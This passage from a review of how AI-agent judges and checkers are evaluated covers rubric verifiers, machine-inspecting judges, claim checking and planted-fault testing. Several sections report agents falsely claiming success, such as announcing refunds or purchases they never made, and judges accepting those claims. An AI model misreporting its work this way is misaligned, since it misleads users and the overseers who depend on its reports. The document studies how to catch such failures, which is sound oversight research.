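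One of the six methods was a simple judge that Wang, Gu and colleagues built for comparison. It receives the task, the actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. It was significantly more accurate than the published methods in 15 of 25 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it used 3,500 tokens (pieces of text or image) per run, compared with 21,900 for one of the published methods.

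Across all six methods, the choice of method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of model explained 21%. Without the two weakest methods, the choice of method explained 11% and the choice of model 49%. A bad design can therefore lower accuracy a lot, but among reasonable designs the model mattered more. Wang, Gu and colleagues did not test the Universal Verifier, so the two studies do not contradict each other. The model also matters in the Universal Verifier. When Rosset and colleagues kept its rubrics fixed and had GPT-5.1 do the scoring, kappa rose to 0.74.

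Models also err in different directions. On the phone runs, Wang, Gu and colleagues found 48 cases that at least four of the five published methods got wrong when using GPT-5-mini, and 30 of these were false alarms. With Qwen2.5-VL they found 78, of which 71 were false reassurances. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and software tools, a Claude-based judge was somewhat strict, catching 54 of 56 failed runs but rejecting 12 of 44 successful ones.

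Developers can also adjust strictness by combining verdicts and changing how many votes a run needs to pass. With GPT-5-mini, requiring three of the six methods to vote for success on a phone run gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%.

The right setting depends on what the verdicts are for. Across 30 combinations of method and model, a judge's precision had no correlation with how well it ranked agents, while its F1 had a correlation of 0.90. Precision may matter more when the verdicts are used as training rewards. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained two agents, each with rewards from a different judge. The judges had the same accuracy, 88.8%, but precisions of 93.7% and 80.2%. The agent trained with the more precise judge reached a best success rate of 42.6%, compared with 39.9% for the other. This is weak evidence,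 because the two agents did equally well on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

### Trust in the agent's report

Judges often accept what an agent writes about its own work. In one run from AgentRewardBench, the user asked the agent to apply a search filter. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

Lù and colleagues also varied what a GPT-4o mini judge could see. Its precision was 64.5% when it saw the final screenshot, and fell only to 60.7% when it had no view of the page but still had the agent's actions and reasoning. The judge evidently based its verdicts mostly on the agent's account.

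*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents falsely claim success in tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a false claim of success, such as the agent reporting a refund it had not made. The share was 45% in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result.

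Advani then asked five judge models to tell these false successes from real ones, using five different prompts. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a random false success a higher failure score than a random real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, scored 0.64. With the message included, the same model scored 0.58. Giving it the benchmark's exact requirements for the task did not help (0.63).

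The judges also gave higher failure scores to agents that admitted failure than to agents that falsely claimed success. Both groups had failed, so a perfect judge would score them alike. This suggests the wording of the final message influenced the verdict. The wording cannot be the only problem, since removing the message helped so little. None of the five models is current, and newer ones may do better.

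In a second experiment in the same paper, Advani gave judges the sequence of software calls from runs in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Advani reports a best AUROC of 0.54 for distinguishing false claims of success from honest admissions of failure. Every run had failed, so the result does not measure how well judges separate failures from successes.

Advani recommends a much simpler monitor, a statistical classifier that looks at the words in the transcript. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. The paper also reports that a reviewer who checked the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 45% of its test runs but about 7% of the classifier's. When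 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes.

The AUROC comparison does not have this problem, and the classifier still leads on it. But the classifier needs labelled examples from the same kind of work. When Advani trained classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, they scored at most 0.70.

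### Lost screenshots and unfinished actions

A judge can also miss the one screenshot that shows the agent's answer is wrong. In a phone run that Sun and colleagues describe, the agent had to choose a park and gave a convincing answer, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park. Two of three judges passed the run.

Judges that see only the end of a run may also mark successful runs as failures. Wang, Gu and colleagues found 12 cases in which GPT-5-mini judges relied on the final screenshot and missed earlier proof that the agent had finished. When they gave their simple judge 48 screenshots instead of one, its accuracy rose by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

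Too many screenshots may hurt as well. Accuracy fell by three to four points when the researchers went from 48 screenshots to 192. They also shrank the images to keep the total number of pixels constant, so the judge may have been unable to read them. Rosset and colleagues argue that a long series of images makes the important one harder to notice, but this experiment cannot separate that effect from the loss of detail.

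Judges also commonly mistake an attempted action for a completed one. In AgentRewardBench, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had bought the cereal. In another run, the agent found the driving time the user wanted but reported the task as impossible. The judge passed this run too, because the driving time had appeared on the screen.

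Action logs make it easy to mistake an attempted action for a completed one. An entry such as "click Save" records what the agent tried to do, and the click may have had no effect. Some recordings also store the screenshot taken before each action instead of the one after it. In a form-filling task, the last image then shows a completed form that the agent may never have submitted.

### Choosing screenshots for each criterion

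The Universal Verifier addresses these problems by looking for evidence on each criterion separately. Rosset and colleagues describe the procedure in detail. In outline, it works like this:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
3. For each criterion, the program keeps the few most relevant screenshots, for example five. When scores are tied, it prefers later ones, because they are more likely to show the current state.
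4. A model writes down what each of these screenshots shows about the criterion.
5. A model scores the rubric using only the agent's actions and text.
6. A model scores it again with the evidence from the screenshots, which overrides anything the agent claimed.
7. A further pass looks for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate.
8. A final step decides whether the user would consider the task done.

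One task was to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and then buy it on Amazon. The most relevant screenshot for identifying the product was number 9, and the most relevant for the purchase was number 13, the last one. On a much longer run, a judge that kept only the final screenshots would have lost the product screenshot.

The two rounds of scoring help expose invented facts. A model that has the screenshots from the start may use them to fill gaps in the agent's account and miss that the agent had no basis for a claim. A difference between the two rounds shows which claims need closer inspection. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning system had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%.

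The procedure needed about 65 model calls to judge one run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, while a simple judge needs one. It also produces many false alarms, some of which may come from attention to trivial faults. An early version failed runs for reasons such as not distinguishing an apartment from a rental unit. Its agreement with people improved when the developer told it to separate minor faults from critical ones.

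### Inspecting the machine

Selecting better evidence from a recording cannot help when the recording does not contain the answer. VeriCUA, the agentic judge from Sun and colleagues, can inspect the computer or phone after the agent has finished, reading its data without changing it. To check whether an agent saved a note with a certain text, for example, VeriCUA first finds out which apps are installed and where they store their data. It then lists requirements, such as that the note exists and contains the text. For each requirement, it chooses whether to look at the screen or run code that reads a file or database.

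VeriCUA treats the agent's statements as claims that can guide where it looks, but only a direct observation can establish that the agent met a requirement. One reading of stored data is enough to confirm a requirement, while rejecting it takes two separate checks. VeriCUA passes the run if it confirms all mandatory requirements, fails the run if it rejects any of them, and otherwise abstains.

In the comparison below, the screenshot judge saw only the instruction and the final screen. The script was a checking program that a model wrote for each task.

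| Test environment | False reassurance: screenshot judge | False reassurance: script | False reassurance: VeriCUA | Share of runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on all runs, abstentions counted as "fail" | Accuracy on decided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 79.5% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% | 86.4% | 91.6% |

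VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. In one case, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. The other two graders passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra files on the phone.

The last column favors VeriCUA because abstaining removes the hardest runs from its score. On the OSWorld runs it left undecided, a verdict of "fail" would have been right only about half the time. Another grader would probably score better too if it could skip its hardest 22%. A fair comparison would score every grader on the same decided runs, or let each one abstain equally often.

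The official checkers supplied the reference labels in all three environments, and their mistakes also affect these figures. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false reassurances on OSWorld were successes that the checker had wrongly marked as failures. Correcting these labels would lower VeriCUA's rate from 13.9% to about 5%. The other graders may have passed some of the same runs, in which case their rates would fall too.

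Sun and colleagues also tested a version of VeriCUA that works from recordings, using the human-labelled runs of OSReward, where its advantage was small. With both judges using Gemini 3 Flash, VeriCUA was right on 87.2% of runs and a single-call judge on 87.0%. On the 284 hardest runs, VeriCUA led by 70.4% to 57.0%, but this subset contains more failures than successes, which favours a strict judge. In balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, the lead was only 68.3% to 65.2%. A single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did about as well as VeriCUA on the hard runs (69.7%) and better on the full set (89.7%).

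The best evidence for VeriCUA supports giving it access to stored data. On AndroidWorld, a version limited to the screen gave a verdict on 45% of runs and was right on 87.9% of those. When it could also run code, it gave a verdict on 82% and was right on 95.1% of those, without judging any more failed runs successful. A team that can keep the machine available after each run therefore has good reason to let the judge inspect it.

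### Checking each claim against its source

A judge with full access can still draw conclusions that its evidence does not support. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Sauron, in which one model gathers evidence and separate checks confirm it.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies that it has done so. One criterion requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data. Sauron's investigating model finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data that the agent had retrieved. It submits each figure as a claim, with its exact location.

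A separate component then fetches the source again. It compares exact values mechanically. If a claim needs interpretation, it sends only the claim and the passage to another model. If the source does not exist or does not support the claim, the investigating model gets the claim back with a reason. The investigating model can use only confirmed claims to support its verdict on the criterion. Here the totals differ, so the verdict is "unmet".

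Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs of a personal assistant, with human verdicts on 2,586 criteria. About 30% of the criteria were unmet, and the F1 scores here count "unmet" as the positive verdict. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron had an F1 of 0.96. Gandalf and Archipelago tied for the best score among the four other graders, at 0.92. Sauron's lead over Gandalf was larger on criteria about the agent's actions (0.97 against 0.90) than on criteria about the result (0.96 against 0.93). Sauron also did well on planted faults.

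Access to the record of the run contributed far more to these scores than checking claims did. On a set of 860 criteria, F1 fell by 0.15 when Sauron could inspect only the final state of the environment. It fell by 0.03 when the researchers switched off claim checking, which also cut the cost by 40%. Gandalf had no access to the record in the main comparison, which probably explains part of Sauron's lead.

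People reviewed all 65 criteria on which Sauron's verdict differed from the human label. In 48 of them, Sauron read the criterion more strictly than the annotators did. In all but three, the dispute was about what the criterion meant, not what had happened. For this grader, clearer criteria would probably help more than better evidence.

Sauron disagreed with people on 2.5% of criteria, and each run had about 26 criteria. If the disagreements were spread at random, about half of the runs would contain at least one. An F1 of 0.96 on criteria therefore does not mean that 96% of runs get the right verdict. The difference matters most when a run has to meet every criterion to pass.

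The rival graders' scores also depend on how researchers set them up. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced Gandalf, a grader that works inside a copy of the agent's environment. For the main test, two investment bankers independently judged 2,464 criteria, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.82. Gandalf had an F1 of 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash, while another grader, Archipelago, had 0.852 at about five times the cost.

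Dücker and colleagues also gave a grader called AutoRubric the full trajectory, and on a second set of personal-assistant tasks it came close to Gandalf's F1 of 0.955. Sanayei and colleagues gave AutoRubric only the agent's final response, and it scored 0.65 on their own personal-assistant tasks. The lower score is a poor guide to what AutoRubric can do, because it was given less information as well as different tasks. In both papers, the new grader came first in a test run by its own developers.

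### Agreement on single steps

A verdict on a whole run does not show where the agent went wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 67,264 human labels on individual steps in desktop runs for *OSWorld-Pro*. Each task consists of subgoals that the agent must complete in order. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress toward it or completed it.

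The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, with people. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Question about the step | People | Judge | Kappa between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 0.987 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 0.847 |
| Does it make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 0.869 |
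| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.940 |

The judge was nearly as good as people at recognising completion but much worse at recognising that a subgoal was impossible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging impossibility is more subjective, since an option that seems to be missing may be hidden in a menu. Subjectivity can explain only part of the gap, because people still agreed well with each other.

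More reasoning raised the judge's score on completion from 67.8 to 94.3, but it also lowered how often the judge called a subgoal impossible, from 9.7% of cases without reasoning to 5.1% at the highest setting. People did so in 15.3% of cases. A judge with this bias is likely to count impossible tasks as agent failures.

Judging steps separately can also make the overall verdict worse. Jang and colleagues tried a step-by-step judge on the phone tasks in iOSWorld and found it more lenient than their whole-run judge. Its kappa with human annotators was between 0.51 and 0.61, while the whole-run judge's was at least 0.64 with every annotator.

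The evidence so far does not show that judges consistently favour agents built on models from their own family. In the phone study by Wang, Gu and colleagues, the Qwen judge was harsher on failed runs by a Qwen agent, and the GPT-5-mini judge treated its own family no differently. Jang and colleagues found that a Gemini judge agreed with people slightly better than a GPT judge did on the runs of a GPT agent, but they had only 32 such runs.

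Using several judges from different companies can't replace human labels. Jang and colleagues compared judges built on several models on 128 iOSWorld runs. Apart from GPT-5.4, an outlier, the judges agreed with each other at kappas of 0.74 to 0.90. Agreement this high doesn't show that their verdicts are correct, because the judges could share the same mistakes.

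## Testing judges with planted faults

Human labels take a long time to produce and are sometimes wrong, so researchers also test judges by planting errors. They take a correct run, insert one fault and check whether the judge detects it. The run needs no annotator, because whoever made the edit knows what is wrong and where.

### How to plant a fault

Suppose an agent has correctly booked a table for Friday. A planted-fault test would go like this:

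1. Confirm that the run is correct. It becomes the clean parent.
2. Make one edit to the agent's actions, such as changing the date it selects from Friday to Saturday.
3. Replay the edited actions from the same starting state, so that every later page follows from the edit.
4. Give the judge both versions in separate calls, without revealing which is which.
5. Compare the two verdicts.

The replay avoids giving the judge an accidental clue. If the tester edited only one line, the record would show the agent selecting Saturday, but the next screenshot would still show Friday. A judge could flag that contradiction without noticing that the date was wrong.

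The method comes from mutation testing, which programmers have used since the 1970s to find out how good their tests are. A tool makes a small change to a program to create a "mutant". A test suite "kills" the mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) cites research that found this score correlates with a test suite's ability to detect real faults in conventional software.

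Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the method to workflows in which several agents pass work to one another. They made 1,084 mutants of ten workflows, for example by letting an agent use a tool that the original forbade. The best of three ordinary test suites detected 72% of the mutants that changed how the agents worked together, but only 56% of those that led to a forbidden tool call. The study evaluated test suites rather than judges, but judges may also miss faults that break nothing visible.

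### Paired discrimination

In software mutation testing, a planted fault counts as caught only if the test result differs from the result on the original program. Many tests of judges report only the share of planted faults that the judge flagged, so a judge that also flags the fault-free originals would score well. These tests also need to measure how often the judge flags the originals.

Mohammadi therefore uses paired discrimination:

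Δ = (faulty versions flagged − clean parents flagged) / number of pairs

Here is an example with ten pairs:

| | Parent flagged | Parent not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty version flagged | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Faulty version not flagged | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The judge flags seven of the ten faults, so its recall is 70%. It also flags five of the ten clean parents, so Δ, the difference between the two rates, is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. In three pairs it flags only the faulty version, and in one it flags only the clean parent, so (3 − 1) / 10 gives the same Δ. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that guesses scores about 0.

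Even 0.2 could be luck here, since the two versions got different verdicts in only four pairs. A judge that could not tell the versions apart would split four such pairs 3 to 1 or more unevenly in 62.5% of tests. This calculation is McNemar's exact test. Bringing that probability below 5% takes at least six such pairs, even if all of them go in the right direction.

### The support-desk experiment

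Mohammadi built a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. A correct agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy and checks eligibility. It then refunds the authorised amount or escalates the case, and replies to the customer. The software issues a refund even if the agent skipped the eligibility check, as a real payment system might.

A fixed script that always follows the procedure produced the clean runs. A second program planted six kinds of fault and replayed each edited run:

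| Fault | Edit | Does the reply change? | Is the refund or escalation still right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | Yes |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product that does not exist | No | Yes |
| Skipped check | Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | No | Only if no restocking fee applies |
| Ignored result | Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | No | No |
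| Early stop | Stops before acting and sends a holding message | Yes | No |
| Invented promise | Adds a false statement to the reply | Yes | Yes |

The test set had 50 runs with each fault and 100 clean runs, 400 in all. Two judges used the same small open model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One received only the request and the final reply, while the other received every step and an instruction to check each one against the procedure.

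| | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step-checking judge: flagged | Step-checking judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Invented argument | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Ignored result | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |
| Clean runs | 33% | | 0% | |

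The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty run and its parent. It gave the same verdict on both in all 151 pairs where it had judged the parent. Its recall of 34% to 76% on these faults therefore doesn't reflect any detection of them.

Recall varied because the judge flagged some kinds of reply far more than others. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but only 10 of the 66 that ended in an escalation. Skipped checks and ignored results occurred only in refund cases, so the judge seemed better at catching those faults.

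This is why each fault needs to be compared with its own parent. Subtracting the judge's overall false alarm rate of 33% from its 76% recall on ignored results would leave 43 percentage points of apparent detection, when the true figure is zero.

Sorting the faults by their consequences does not solve the problem either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing action, and 45% of the rest. After pairing, these figures fall to 39% and 5%, and the judge's remaining detections all come from the two fault types that change the reply.

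When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge's recall on the four invisible faults fell to between 20% and 26%. Paired discrimination remained zero, so a developer who tracked only recall would have wrongly concluded that the judge's performance had changed a lot.

The step-checking judge caught all 200 of these faults without flagging a clean run, but it missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. The promises came from four fixed sentences. The judge flagged the one about a €10 voucher in all 8 runs that contained it, but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, but the record showed no cancellation. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and called the run clean with a stated confidence of 0.92.

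Mohammadi took three verdicts per run from the same model and used the majority, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The majority verdict missed 42 invented promises, and the model had failed to flag 32 of them in any of its three verdicts.

The two judges differed in both their instructions and what they could see, so Mohammadi tested each difference separately. On faults that leave the reply unchanged, a judge that saw only the reply scored about zero, even when told to check each step. A judge that saw every step scored 0.69 when told to assess only the reply and 1.00 when told to check each step. With the reply-only instruction, it caught every refund made without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 wrong-tool faults, which were less serious.

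Recall can be misleading because a judge can raise it by flagging almost every run. Llama 3.1, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Its recall was 99%, the highest of any judge in the study, and its F1 was 0.85 because three-quarters of the runs were faulty, but its paired discrimination was only −0.01.

### What 0 of 100 leaves open

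A judge that flags none of 100 clean runs could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 3%, by the 3/n rule. Mohammadi's slightly wider interval extends to 3.6%. A false alarm rate that high would matter a great deal where faults are rare.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty. The step-checking judge caught 86% of all planted faults, so it would flag about 43 of the 50. If its false alarm rate were 3.6%, it would also flag about 34 of the 950 clean runs. Its precision would then be 43 / (43 + 34), or about 55%, although its precision in the test was 100%. To be confident of at least 90% precision under these conditions, a tester would need about 600 clean runs with no false alarms.

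The clean runs also have to resemble real work. All 100 in this experiment followed the same six-step script, but real agents can do a task correctly in many ways. Mohammadi gave a step-checking judge 47 runs from a real agent, all of which a rule-based checker had passed, and the judge flagged four. Each of the four contained a repeated call, which may be a real fault that the checker had no rule for.

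### Matching the clean version to the fault

If only the faulty reply contains an extra sentence, a judge could score well by flagging any reply with an extra sentence. Sanayei and colleagues avoided this in several of their tests of Sauron by editing both versions. To test for false claims, they added a true claim to one reply and a false claim to the other. To test for false denials, they ended both replies with a statement that the agent had sent nothing to outsiders, then inserted a message to an outsider into one of the records, making the denial false in that version.

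The suite has 637 pairs, 49 for each of 13 fault types. The graders judged each version in a pair on one criterion. For three fault types, the criterion described a violation, so the right answer for the faulty version was "met". A grader that always gave the same answer would therefore gain nothing on 12 of the 13 types.

All the graders used GPT-5.6 Sol. Agent-as-a-Judge, which the comparison also includes, follows a fixed procedure for retrieving files and parts of the trajectory.

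| Grader | Faults caught | Clean versions flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| AutoRubric with full trajectory | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf with full trajectory | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
| Gandalf, default view | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| AutoRubric, default view | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

The default views of Gandalf and AutoRubric did not show many of the faults, and both judges' scores rose sharply when they received the trajectory. Sauron did better still, but it scored only 0.69 when Sanayei and colleagues moved an action to after the final reply. AutoRubric with the full trajectory scored 1.00 on this fault.

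The scoring rule probably exaggerates some of the differences. In one fault type, the stored data no longer match what the agent reported. AutoRubric had no access to stored data, so it should have been unable to distinguish the faulty and clean versions and should have scored near zero, but it scored −0.94. The rule counts an abstention as a missed fault on the faulty version and as a false alarm on the clean one, so a grader that always abstained would score −1. AutoRubric may have abstained, which is a reasonable response to missing evidence.

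The 97% also comes from an easier task than finding an unexpected fault, because each criterion specified what to check, such as whether a certain call had succeeded. The support-desk judge had to search the whole run for anything wrong, although its instructions listed the six types of fault.

### Faults in the evidence

Some judges decide from a file of evidence collected by other software, without reading the trajectory. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) tested two such judges on changes to computer networks. Each judge had to decide whether readings from routers established that a change had worked.

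The researchers made four altered versions of each of six fault-free files. The first version contained an outdated reading, and the second contained one that a later reading contradicted. The third attributed a reading to a command that was not part of the check, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw router output. All 24 altered files were correctly formatted and passed the system's existing automatic checks.

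Judges built on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark accepted all six sound files and all 24 altered ones in each of three repetitions. Their perfect consistency did not indicate accuracy, because both had a paired discrimination of zero, the same as a judge that flags everything.

A simple rule-based program accepted the six valid files and rejected the 24 altered ones. This supports using a rule to check for a known defect when one can be written, such as a rule that compares a reading's timestamp with the time of the last change. It does not show that rules are better in general, because Zhang and colleagues had written these rules for exactly these four defects.

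### Runs cut short

Removing the end of a correct run is another way to plant a fault. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tested graders for MiniWeb, a collection of 65 mock websites. It cut each of 183 recordings of people completing tasks just before the last required step, which gave 182 usable near-misses. The cut versions also lacked the agent's answer.

A judge built on Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 97.8% of the complete recordings and 6 of the 182 near-misses, so its paired discrimination was about 0.95. The benchmark's scripted checkers also passed 6 near-misses. The complete recordings were an easy test for the judge because its reference answers came from the same recordings.

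Cut recordings are easy to make and test for a common error, which is mistaking a nearly finished task for a finished one. But they contain no reply from the agent, whereas an agent that stops early often writes one claiming success, which makes real failures more convincing. Adding a false claim of completion to the cut version would make the test harder and more realistic.

### Planted faults and agents' own mistakes

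The main objection to these tests is that agents may not fail in the ways testers imagine. Several studies have tried the same judge on planted faults and on mistakes agents made themselves, and the judge usually did worse on the agents' mistakes.

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison. In its benchmark, MBABench-2.0, agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. A judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol checks up to 109 criteria per spreadsheet, such as whether formulas contain numbers that belong in a separate list of assumptions. For each criterion, the researchers made a clean example and one with a violation that was unambiguous but not obvious. The judge graded all 218 examples three times. Experts then graded 12 real spreadsheets by four agents, which gave 1,152 verdicts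 to compare.

| Judge | Measure | Planted faults | Agents' own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poeltl and colleagues | Violations missed | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Poeltl and colleagues | Satisfied criteria flagged | 0.31% | 1.82% |
| Pham-Dinh and colleagues | Accuracy | 98.2% | 92.2% |
| Mohammadi, step-checking | Early stops missed | 6 of 50 | 7 of 13 |

The small difference in false flags on MBABench-2.0 matters a lot because each spreadsheet has to satisfy 109 criteria. If the judge's errors were independent, a flawless spreadsheet would avoid any false flags about 71% of the time at the rate from the planted examples, but only about 14% of the time at the rate from real spreadsheets. The benchmark therefore tolerates a few violations, and Poeltl and colleagues calculate that a flawless spreadsheet passes about 95% of the time. They could not have chosen that tolerance well from the planted examples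 alone.

In MiniWeb, the type of error changed too. The near-misses tested whether the judge would pass a failed run, but a human audit of 120 agent runs suggests that nearly all of its mistakes in practice were rejections of successful runs. That estimate is rough because much of it depends on three runs that both graders failed but a person passed. The 98.2% is also inflated because a third of the constructed cases were empty runs, all of which the judge rejected.

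Mohammadi's result shows that a planted fault can be the same type as a real one and still be unrealistic. The agent, built on the same model as the judge, attempted 60 support-desk tasks. The rule-based checker flagged 13 runs, all of them early stops. In the planted early stops, the agent ended by saying it was looking into the request, but in the seven real ones that the step-checking judge missed, its reply sounded like a resolution. Adjusting the planted results for how often each fault type occurs would not have revealed this difference, because the judge had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops.

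Even the ranking of the two judges became uncertain, because there were only 13 faulty runs and the checker that supplied the labels could not detect wrong tools or invented promises. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the 47 others, a difference of 46 percentage points between the two rates. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the faulty runs and 4 of the others, a difference of 38 points.

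Sauron also outperformed Gandalf on real errors. Sanayei and colleagues tested both graders on TRAIL, a set of 148 recorded agent runs in which people had marked 841 errors. Sauron located 73% of the marked errors per run in general assistant tasks and 43% in software tasks, compared with 53% and 24% for Gandalf. Sauron's scores were far below its 97% on planted faults, but this test was much harder because the graders had to look for 21 kinds of error across the whole record, without access to the final state of the environment.

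Mistakes in the human labels may explain part of the gap in these comparisons. In MiniWeb, two people agreed on 93.2% of the runs that neither had marked as unsure. That is close to the judge's 92.2% agreement with the human labels, so some of the judge's apparent errors were probably mistakes by the annotators.

Real runs also cannot replace planted faults for testing rare mistakes. None of the 13 faults that the checker found in Mohammadi's agent runs was a refund without an eligibility check, so those runs can't show whether the judge would catch one. To find out, a developer has to plant that mistake or wait for it to happen.

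The two methods work best in sequence. A planted-fault test can quickly rule out a judge that flags everything, accepts everything or can't see the information it needs. For judges that pass, human-labelled runs by the actual agents give a better estimate of the error rates. Each fault that a judge misses in those runs can become a template for new planted faults. In the support-desk case, the next version of the early stop should end with a confident reply instead of a holding message.

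## Testing scripted checkers with right and wrong solutions

Running a scripted checker on solutions that the tester already knows to be right or wrong is a more reliable way to test its verdicts than reading its source code. Reading the code works poorly because it shows which conditions the checker tests, and the worst faults are often conditions that its writer left out.

### Building a suite of candidates

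Suppose a customer returns an $80 pair of shoes. The shop keeps a 10% restocking fee, so the agent has to refund $72 and mark the order as returned. A checker then inspects the shop's database. Testing the checker requires a suite of candidates, which are solutions whose correct verdicts are already known.

The table shows how a small suite would expose two faulty checkers. Checker A passes any run that creates a refund for the order. Checker B passes only runs that repeat the reference solution's exact sequence of calls.

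| Candidate | What the agent does | Correct verdict | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Refunds $72 and marks the order as returned | pass | pass | pass |
| Harmless variant | Looks up the order a second time, then does the same | pass | pass | **fail** |
| No-op | Does nothing | fail | fail | fail |
| Missing step | Refunds $72 but leaves the order open | fail | **pass** | fail |
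| Wrong value | Refunds $80 and marks the order as returned | fail | **pass** | fail |

Both checkers accept the reference and reject the no-op, so a suite with only those two candidates would reveal neither fault.

A program can make most candidates. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) started from the reference solution's list of actions. It removed one step or changed one value slightly to make a near-miss, and added a read-only lookup to make a harmless variant. For tasks that had a reference script instead of a list of actions, it cut the script short or damaged its output, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1 or deleting a record.

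Good harmless variants take more thought. An extra lookup barely differs from the reference, so it won't show whether a checker rejects a different but equally valid route. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 4,993 candidates for 222 tasks, including 1,344 valid variants, of which 840 changed only the presentation and 504 used another implementation or route. Some of their wrong candidates complete the task but break something else. In the shoe example, an agent might issue the right refund but also cancel another order.

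A developer who adjusts a checker until it handles one suite correctly needs a new suite to measure its accuracy. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), the researchers finalized their checker's thresholds before making 400 valid and 800 invalid outputs for 100 tasks. Two people then judged 200 of these outputs without seeing the intended labels or the checker's verdicts.

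### The five gates

Zhang and colleagues used candidate suites to decide which official checkers, meaning those released with a benchmark, they could trust. They used up to five tests, which they call gates:

1. The checker accepts the reference solution.
2. The checker accepts some candidates and rejects others.
3. Deleting one of the checker's conditions changes the verdict on at least one candidate.
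4. A person settles every mismatch between a candidate's intended label and the checker's verdict.
5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

Without the first gate, a checker that rejects everything would seem excellent at catching wrong solutions. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of chip-design benchmarks, ran each unmodified reference design before planting any errors. In some benchmarks, the reference design's module name did not match the name used in the tests. Unless this was corrected, every version of the design would fail, and the tests would appear to catch every planted error.

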